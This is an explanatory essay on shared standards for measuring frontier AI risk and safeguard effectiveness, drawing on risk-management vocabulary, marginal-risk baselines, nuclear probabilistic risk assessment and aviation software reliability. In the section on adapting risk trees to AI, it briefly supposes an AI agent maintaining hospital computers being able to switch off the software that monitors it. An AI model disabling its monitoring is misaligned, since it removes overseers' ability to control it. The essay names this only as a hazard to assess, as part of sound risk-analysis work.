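# Common standards for AI risk and for the effectiveness of safeguards: the open problems

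## What it means to measure an AI risk and to reduce it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on computers on their own. Some of these abilities can also do harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief. Developers respond with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Governments, companies and standards bodies want a shared way to state how dangerous a system is and how much a safeguard reduces the danger, but as of October 2026 they have not agreed on one.

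Other industries handle such questions through risk management, a discipline with its own vocabulary, a usual sequence of steps and many published standards. However, most of its standards for AI predate frontier systems and address narrow AI, meaning software for a limited task. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, in which 29 researchers survey what remains unsolved.

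### The terms

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

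A model's ability to write attack code is a hazard in this sense even if nobody ever uses it. The risk also depends on factors such as who has access to the model, how often they attempt attacks, how good the target's defences are, and how much damage a break-in does. The same model can therefore pose different risks in two countries, and testing the model alone cannot reveal the difference.

Some fields define risk differently. ISO 31073, the general vocabulary of risk management, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. Under this definition, a company can list the loss of a contract as a risk alongside the loss of a life. The British product-safety regulator, OPSS, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will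 cause harm. The narrower ISO/IEC definition is the useful one for harm to the public, and Ziosi and colleagues give it priority for that reason.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm, and a safeguard is a mitigation in or around an AI system. The ISO/IEC guide ranks inherently safe design as the best mitigation, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third, because properties built into a product tend to last, whereas guards can fail and people can ignore instructions. In AI, removing dangerous material from the training data resembles safe design, and filtering the finished model's answers is closer to a guard. But the ranking does not apply perfectly to AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that data filtering can prevent a model from learning a complex scientific subject but works badly against simpler tendencies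 such as toxic language.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. It is hard to determine because it can include risks that nobody has identified, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, and because controls do not always have the effect their designers assumed.

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for how much risk is tolerable. Every product carries some risk, and the ISO/IEC guide defines "safe" only as free from intolerable risk. Ziosi and colleagues give two numerical examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, a common rule is to reduce the risk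 as far as reasonably practicable. Both criteria are set per unit of exposure, the flight-hour or the plant-year. There is no obvious equivalent unit for a frontier model, which millions of people may use for unrelated purposes.

### The steps

The usual stages of risk management are planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For example, a developer might go through these stages before releasing a model that can find flaws in software.

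In planning, the developer sets out what the system is for, who will use it and which misuse is foreseeable. It also sets the acceptance criterion at this stage, because a developer that chooses its criterion after seeing the results can always choose one that it meets.

Identification produces a list of hazards, the events they could lead to, the consequences, and the controls already in place. Engineers have structured methods for this, such as the hazard and operability study, in which they take each parameter of an industrial process and use guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to consider what would follow if it deviated from the design. Such methods suit systems with clear boundaries, and Ziosi and colleagues expect them to work less well on a general-purpose model whose effects depend on how people and other software use it. Records of past incidents help only in part, because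 many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour whatever attracted public attention, and they cannot contain an event that has never happened. According to the ISO/IEC guide, an absence of accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk.

Risk analysis assigns a likelihood and a severity to each item on the list. AI practice differs most from the older fields at this step. Developers mostly run capability tests, which show what a model can do and so provide evidence about a hazard. Turning that evidence into a risk estimate also requires accounting for attackers, defences and losses, and Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to do this.

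Evaluation compares the estimate with the criterion. If the risk is too high, the developer adds mitigations and repeats the analysis, because the mitigations change the system and its risk has to be estimated again. The loop ends when the risk is tolerable or the developer abandons the release. At this stage the developer should also check that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one.

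### A formula and an invented example

For deliberate misuse, the simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is a product:

*yearly risk = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success*

For accidents, "attempts" becomes "uses" and "success" becomes "failure". Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try to extort companies 100 times a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs 10 million dollars. An AI system then raises the chance of success to 3%, and a safeguard on the system lowers it to 2.2%.

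| Invented situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success (million dollars) | Yearly risk (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 100 | 2% | 10 | 20 |
| AI help, no safeguard | 100 | 3% | 10 | 30 |
| AI help with safeguard | 100 | 2.2% | 10 | 22 |

Three statements about the safeguard are all true. It cuts the total risk by 27%, from 30 million dollars a year to 22 million. It cuts the risk that the AI system added by 80%, from 10 million to 2 million. Even with the safeguard, the world is 2 million dollars a year worse off than it was without the system. A developer will be tempted to publish the 80%, and a critic can answer with the 2 million without contradicting it. A standard that demands "a risk reduction of at least 50%" therefore has to specify which risk must fall by that much.

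The example also shows that a test of the success rate alone can miss the effect of a change in the number of attempts. If the AI system attracts amateurs who would never have tried before, and attempts rise from 100 to 150, the yearly risk with the same safeguard is 33 million dollars, which is more than the table gives for the system without any safeguard. The safeguard still cuts the total risk by 27%, but it now cuts the AI-added risk by 48% (from 25 million to 13 million dollars) instead of 80%.

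Multiplying likelihood by severity hides the difference between frequent small losses and a rare catastrophe. Two successful attacks a year that cost 10 million dollars each average 20 million dollars a year, and so does a 20-billion-dollar catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, but few governments would treat them alike. Risk standards therefore allow more than one value, or a probability distribution, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can compress the uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

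Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the system and the risk at some stated baseline. In the example, it is the part AI added, 10 million dollars before the safeguard and 2 million after it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data for estimating an absolute probability. A similar difficulty arises when an AI system is to replace an existing process in ordinary business software, because the correct outcomes needed to judge either one are often late, expensive to obtain or unknowable. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for assessing marginal risk without those outcomes. European transport regulation has long had a rule based on this kind of comparison, which requires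 a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

The weak point is the choice of baseline. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as possible baselines, and each gives a different answer for the same system. In the invented example, again with 100 attempts a year, the first model leaves a residual risk of 22 million dollars a year. Five more models follow, each raising the chance of success by another 0.2 percentage points. Each adds only 2 million dollars when measured against its predecessor, but after all five the yearly risk is 32 million dollars, more than the first model would have caused with no safeguard. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model seems to add little risk compared with the models already available, while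 the total grows unacceptable. A baseline fixed before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, would reveal this growth. The paper also found that developers are inconsistent in specifying whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI.

### Three kinds of standard

A technical standard is an agreed document that lets different parties use the same terms, methods or requirements. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* sorts standards by purpose, from shared vocabularies to rules for connecting products. For AI risk, the most important distinction is among standards for managing risk, standards for testing, and limits.

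A management standard prescribes how an organisation deals with risk. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which requires organisations to establish roles, risk processes and continuous improvement loops, according to the *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. A company can meet these requirements and still release a dangerous system, because conformity shows only that it has the required processes, not how much risk remains after they are applied.

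A test standard prescribes how to carry out a measurement, such as which tasks to set, how many tries to allow and what tools the model may use. A limit sets how much of the measured quantity is acceptable. A single requirement often contains both. For example, the ISO/IEC guide recommends requirements such as a maximum stopping distance in metres for a machine travelling at 20 km/h, where the distance is the limit and the speed is a test condition. AI Standards Hub accordingly groups test methods with performance requirements. Separating them is useful for frontier AI because countries might agree on how to measure a system's risk well before they agree on how much risk to accept.

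Countries have a different reason to share each kind of standard. With a common management standard, a developer can run one risk process for all its markets, and regulators can compare the records of different companies. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that national and regional technical requirements raise compliance costs for businesses of all sizes and could slow work across borders. The duplication it describes is real, although the Chamber can be expected to dislike national rules because it represents business and favours market-driven standards.

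A common test lets one country use another's results. Suppose one institute measures a 3% success rate for AI-assisted attacks and a second measures 2.2%. Unless both used the same method, nobody can tell whether the safeguard improved between the tests or the tests differed. Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes in prompt wording and set-up can shift evaluation results. *Role of standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, connects the gaps in AI standards with uncertainty for companies that try to comply, less useful audits and weaker assurance for customers, government and the public.

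There are two arguments for a common limit. First, a model that one country allows under a lax limit can help attackers anywhere. Second, companies could use each other's weak safeguards to justify their own. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies whose safety policies refer, openly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline.

A common limit is also the hardest to agree on. The ISO/IEC guide defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and those values differ between societies. Two governments can accept the same measurement of 22 million dollars a year and disagree, in good faith, about whether the system's benefits justify the risk.

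### Why the problems are still open

Ziosi and colleagues collected the unsolved problems at each of the five steps of risk management and sorted them by the obstacle to solving them.

Scientists have not reached a consensus on some of the open problems, such as how to judge the effectiveness of a control that has not been in use for long, or how to keep a capability test valid as models grow more capable. The survey puts 8 problems in this group. A common test would depend on several of them, and drafting committees cannot settle them by negotiation because the necessary evidence is missing.

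The largest group, with 18 problems, consists of conflicts between AI practice and established risk management frameworks, where one or the other has to change. The frameworks call for defining acceptable risk in terms of harm, whereas AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The frameworks also call for combining separate risks into an overall judgement, but it is unclear how to add the risk of a cyberattack to the risk of a privacy violation, or whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole system unacceptable.

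Another 12 problems arise because people poorly apply what they already agree on. Risk standards call for independent review, yet in many early audits that counted as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Money, law or public pressure might fix this, but more research will not.

Some problems could fit in more than one group. For example, the survey puts the question of how to keep marginal risk comparable under "poor application", but it could also count as a conflict with established practice, because developers use several baselines and have no shared one. The counts also don't measure difficulty. The survey cautions that a short list of problems in an area may only mean that nobody has yet understood the area well enough to state them.

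A method of measurement can support a standard that several countries would accept if it meets three conditions. It must quantify the risk, using a range that reflects the uncertainty if a single number isn't possible. It must measure how much a mitigation changes that risk. If it comes from another field, such as nuclear power or aviation, it must also work for a technology that changes every few months and that some users will deliberately use to cause harm.

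## Nuclear power: calculating the chance of an accident

In the early 1970s, American regulators needed the probability of a disaster that had never happened. The country's commercial nuclear plants, about 50 in all, had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and their fuel had never melted. That record could rule out a very high accident rate, but it could not distinguish one accident per thousand reactor-years from one per million. An official study in 1957 had estimated only how much harm a large accident could do, because experts at the time did not think anyone could calculate its probability.

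Probabilistic risk assessment can estimate the chance of an accident without a record of past ones. It breaks the accident down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake, that engineers have seen often enough to count. The first large application to a complex engineered system was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. According to a later NRC history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by using the method to compare meltdowns with other catastrophes.

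### Event trees and fault trees

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If water stops carrying that heat away, the fuel melts and can release its radioactive contents. Plants therefore have backup cooling systems, and analysts have to calculate how often all of them would fail in the same accident.

An event tree starts with one failure in the plant and follows it forwards in time. At each safety system, the tree splits into two branches, one where the system works and one where it fails. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. In a hypothetical plant, a cooling pipe breaks on average 0.01 times a year, or once a century. Either of two backup systems can cool the core alone, and each fails 1% of the time when needed.

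| Path after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First backup works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 | Core stays cool |
| First backup fails, second works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000099 | Core stays cool |
| Both backups fail | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 | Core melts |

The last line of the calculation is one accident in a million years. Engineers can reach this figure without observing a plant for that long, because a few hundred tests of a backup system are enough to show a failure rate of around 1%.

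When nobody has tested the whole system, the analyst has to calculate the 1% from the failure rates of its parts. In a fault tree, the analyst works backwards from an unwanted event, here the failure of one backup to deliver water, to everything that could cause it. Logic gates show how the causes combine. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and the probabilities roughly add up if they are small. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

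Suppose the pump fails to start 0.4% of the time, a valve sticks 0.3% of the time, and a maintenance crew has left the system switched off 0.2% of the time. The system also fails if it has no electricity, which happens only when the main power line is down (2%) AND the standby generator fails (5%). The chance of both is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. These four causes meet at an OR gate, and their probabilities add up to 1%.

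The event tree multiplied the two 1% figures, which is correct only if the backups fail independently. Now suppose the designer connected both of them to the same power line and the same generator. Loss of electricity accounts for a tenth of each system's failures, and it now disables both systems at once. Each still fails 1% of the time, so testing them one at a time would reveal nothing new. But the chance that both fail together is now

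*0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081*

where 0.001 is the shared loss of power and 0.009 is each system's chance of failing for any other reason. With 0.01 pipe breaks a year, this gives about 11 accidents in a million years instead of one.

Adding a third backup that runs on the same electricity supply as the others lowers the accident rate by only about 7%, whereas it would make the accident a hundred times rarer if all failures were independent. A separate power source would lower the rate far more. The same arithmetic applies to layered AI safeguards when one trick can defeat several filters.

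### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

Rasmussen's team studied two reactors of different designs, traced thousands of accident paths through event trees, and used fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail. They then calculated deaths and damage for 140,000 combinations of possible radioactivity releases, weather data and census data.

The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Across the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980, the chance of a core melt was one in 200 each year. The most likely core melt would kill nobody. An accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon afterwards had a chance of one in 100 million per reactor per year. The team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of 5 either way, so the chance of a core melt could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor per year.

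The Executive Summary, written for the public, compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. The reactors together had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing 1,000 people, as did meteorites. This comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the summary also predicted about 170 additional cancers a year, declining over the following decades.

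Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the regulator appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included earlier critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that a factor of 5 understated the uncertainty, but could not offer a better figure. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

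The most striking error concerned failures that share a cause. Control rods slide into a reactor's core to stop the chain reaction, and one rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, three neighbouring rods fail together once in a trillion attempts. If the other two rods also fail in one of every hundred such failures, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Rasmussen's team did not know which assumption was closer to the truth, so it took the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product) and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is 500 times as high. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind".

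A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown that a single cause can disable safety systems that are supposed to be independent. The builders had broken the rules for keeping the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours the crew had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves, and the only water still reaching the reactor came from a pump not designed for the purpose. The crew improvised, repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

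The study did not present fire as an important cause of accidents. Its analysis of Browns Ferry, in an appendix, treated the failure of the last four valves as random in time, but those valves shared an air tank, which had run empty. Lewis and colleagues remarked that the same formula would give a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of fuel a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

Some errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The trees made little allowance for operators rescuing a plant, as the Browns Ferry crew did. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compares the group's findings with those of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and concludes that the estimates were most likely too pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than 4. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but Lewis and colleagues had not ruled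 it out.

The NRC (1979) responded to the review with a policy statement on 18 January, withdrawing its endorsement of the Executive Summary and agreeing that the study's peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, a campaign group, quotes a further passage in which the commissioners said they did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactivity, and nobody died at the time. The accident is rated 5 out of 7 on the international nuclear event scale. It affected the study's standing in two ways.

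A single accident cannot establish a rate, but this one made the headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years harder to believe. If American plants had by then run for about 400 reactor-years, that rate implied only a 2% chance of any core melt in that time. Even a rate of one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the stated range, implied a chance of only about 10%.

Yet the accident also helped restore the method's reputation. The study had identified small losses of coolant, disturbances that force a shutdown, and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Three Mile Island involved all three. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this finding. They had recommended using the method mainly to rank accident paths, and trusting its absolute probabilities only where the data were adequate. Ranking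 had already proved useful. The trees had shown that a problem with check valves was the largest contributor to core melts in one of the two reactor types, and the affected plants had dealt with it by the time of the review.

### How probabilities became limits

The 1975 study left it to "a broader segment of society" to decide whether the risk was acceptable, but in practice regulators decided. In August 1986, after public comment and a trial period, the NRC's commissioners adopted two numerical safety goals in a policy statement. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

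These goals limit the risk to people rather than the rate of accidents. An American's chance of dying in any accident was about one in 1,600 a year, according to the 1969 statistics that the NRC study used. The first goal would therefore have allowed a risk of about one in 1.6 million a year. Checking a plant against such a goal requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and where people live, so the regulator's staff began using a simpler benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years.

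Whether the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 meets that benchmark depends on the uncertainty around it. The 1986 policy specified mean estimates, but the study reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. In a distribution with a long upper tail, such as the lognormal that the team used, the mean is higher than the median. If a factor of 5 either way covers 90% of the probability, a median of one in 20,000 corresponds to a mean of about one in 12,400, which meets the benchmark. If the true factor is 10, the mean rises to about one in 7,500 and the plant misses it. An analyst can therefore make a plant pass by understating the uncertainty.

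Britain's nuclear safety regulator, then the Health and Safety Executive, published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988, after a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor, and revised it in 1992. The report set the highest tolerable risk of death from a large industrial plant at one in 1,000 a year for a worker and one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. It classed a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

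These limits are per person per year, not per plant-year, and the two can differ greatly. If a plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years, and the accident has a 1% chance of killing a particular neighbour, that neighbour's risk is one in a million per year.

Between the two limits, the operator must still make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. This duty predates the numerical limits. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Parliament made reasonable practicability a general test in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In an invented example, a new valve costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £2 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve, but the operator may still have to install it, because £3 million is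 not grossly more than £2 million.

In the United States, a handful of appointed commissioners chose the numbers, while in Britain judges and Parliament created the duty and a regulator chose the numbers. Other countries did not simply copy either set. There was wider agreement on limiting damage to the reactor. In 1988, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended that existing plants suffer severe core damage no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and new plants no more than once in 100,000. Each national regulator decided whether to make these figures binding, and Finland required new plants to meet the stricter one. Countries could agree on a physical event and a way of calculating its frequency without agreeing on how many deaths are tolerable.

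### Trees for AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies the method to a technology that has no long record of component failures. The assessor starts from the aspects of an AI system instead of a list of known accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the four groups of aspects as capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what the system's tools and access allow it to do) and impact domains (where the harm would occur). The assessor considers how each aspect could act as a bottleneck and how it interacts with the others, and treats both competence and incompetence as sources of hazard.

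An assessor might study an AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers. The assessor can trace forwards, as in an event tree, from the agent's ability to run commands. An agent that is bad at this may delete patient records by mistake, while one that is good at it may also be able to switch off the software that monitors it. The assessor can also trace backwards, as in a fault tree, from doctors being unable to open any records, and list what the agent would need to cause that. If every path to that outcome requires permission to change the main database, that permission is a bottleneck, and removing it blocks them all.

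The assessor then places each risk in a band on a standard scale and records the assumptions and doubts behind the choice. A workbook guides the process, and a report card collects the results. Bands avoid the false precision of the 1975 figures, but they measure a safeguard's effect only coarsely. Suppose one band runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 a year. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 8 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 leaves it in the same band. Another that cuts it from 1.1 in 10,000 to 0.9 in 10,000 moves it down a band, though the reduction is much smaller. A common standard would also need evidence that different assessors put the same system in the same band.

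Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. They are more cautious about the older method behind it, because nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant fails, while a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide its errors, and makes decisions in ways that people cannot easily inspect.

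Nobody can list every way a reactor can fail either. Lewis and colleagues considered a complete tree of failures impossible in principle and asked only for reasonable assurance that the missing paths add little to the risk. That assurance is easier to give for reactors than for AI. Rasmussen's team could argue that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, so even a path they had missed would have to include that event. There is no known event that general-purpose AI would similarly have to go through before causing serious harm. Analysts can apply the same tools to one kind of harm, as in a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but this doesn't give them the system's total risk.

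Deliberate misuse creates a different difficulty because attackers, unlike faulty valves, search for a system's weakest part. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from each failure and switch methods when defenders block one, so a probability measured last month may already be wrong.

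Analysts can respond by making separate estimates for attackers with stated skills, budgets and numbers of tries. They can also use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it, and update it as new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues see promise in these networks but note that large ones are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement in the reactor study where the experts had relevant experience, pointing out that betting odds predict horse races remarkably well over time. They advised more caution about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. Estimates for a new kind of AI-assisted attack call for similar caution, because experts have little experience of such attacks.

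AI systems also change much faster than reactors. Even for reactors, Lewis and colleagues objected that Rasmussen's team had extended its 1975 results from two plants to 98 others without estimating the added uncertainty. One of the two plants had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed emergency shutdown by a factor of 10, and many of the other 98 lacked it. A new version of an AI model, or the same version with new tools, can differ from its predecessor in equally important ways. It may also arrive within months, so a three-year study would describe a product that its developer had already replaced.

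However, a tree's structure can stay valid longer than its numbers, so an assessor may need to re-estimate only the branches that a new version affects. Lewis and colleagues wanted the regulator to have a formal, continuing process for adding new failure data to its calculations, and Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can maintain and update AI risk models. For frontier AI, such an institution would have to keep up with new releases, and developers would have to tell it what they had changed.

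## Aviation: how rare a failure testing can prove

Nuclear limits on core damage apply to a whole reactor, but the best-known limit in aviation applies separately to each kind of system failure that could bring down an airliner. Each may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can show that much of an aircraft's hardware meets this limit, but not that its software does. AI is also software, so how aviation deals with this problem matters for AI.

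### One in a billion flight hours

The limit comes from the accident record, as explained in *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, the forerunner of today's European regulator, EASA. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so system faults should cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours.

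No single designer can check this total, because it depends on every system in the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. They divided the total equally among them, which allowed each condition a probability of one in a billion per hour. The JAA called the figure of 100 arbitrary.

Fleets fly so much that a limit of one in a billion is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, there would be about ten accidents on average in that fleet over the same period.

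The number is in official guidance, not in law. The current American version, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulation and allows others. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA also planned to apply the number to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

### What a run without failures proves

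Suppose engineers run *n* independent trials of a system and see no failures. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p ≈ 3/n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1%.

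The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show by testing alone that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one unit running day and night, or 340 years with 1,000 units. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route. They found that an observer who knows nothing about a program in advance, and then watches it run without failure, should give it an even chance of running for as long again. After a thousand hours without failure, for example, the program has an even chance of lasting another thousand. To conclude from those thousand hours that it will probably last a million, the observer must have more or less believed it beforehand.

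### Why software is harder

Hardware engineers avoid impractically long tests of a whole system by testing its parts and combining the results, as in the nuclear fault trees. This works if the parts fail independently, as physical parts often do because they wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in the program is in every copy from the start, so a backup computer running the same program fails on the same input.

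Butler and Finelli, who both worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined two possible solutions to this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

One was to extrapolate from debugging. As programmers fix bugs, failures become rarer, and a statistical model can project the trend. In one experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends for six such programs to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach that level would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

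Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, and those that remain are rare and hard to find. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A study of some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

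The other approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority's output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs each, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Later experiments found that several versions do better than one, but by much less than they would if failures were independent.

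Testing cannot establish that the versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a rate of 3 joint failures in 100 million hours, more than 300 times too low.

They concluded that regulators must either settle for a level of reliability that testing can show or give up on measuring reliability, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini likewise held that a team that achieved higher reliability than testing can show would not know it until the product had been in service for a very long time.

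These conclusions apply to extreme requirements. Butler and Finelli set the threshold at about one failure in ten million hours and accepted that engineers can measure more modest levels of reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who merely follows a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce the risk. This is compatible with the older results. Littlewood and Strigini later complained, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developer can practically collect.

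### What engineers do instead

Aviation relies first on a rule that does not depend on probabilities. Designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and the aircraft must still be able to land safely. According to the JAA, even an extensive service record "can never be enough" to justify an exception.

A backup can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours. When the main system fails, the backup will have gone 500 hours on average since its last check, so there is a 0.5% chance that it is already broken. Both would then be out of action together 5 times in 100 million hours, which is 50 times the limit. If the crew instead checks the backup before every ten-hour flight, the rate falls a hundredfold and meets the limit. The FAA's *System Safety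 Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules on such hidden failures because the old rules had allowed the agency to certify aircraft in which a hidden failure plus one more fault could cause an accident.

For software, regulators control how developers work. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more stringent the required process.

| Severity of the failure | Effect | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | Software level |
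|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | No safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | A |

Under DO-178C, the current software standard, developers must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level A, for example, their tests must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. The JAA exempted software from the numerical rates in the table because nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain in a finished program.

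Other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels. Level 1 corresponds to one dangerous failure in 100,000 to a million hours of continuous operation. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 corresponds to one in 100 million to a billion hours. The standard recommends more demanding software development methods at higher levels.

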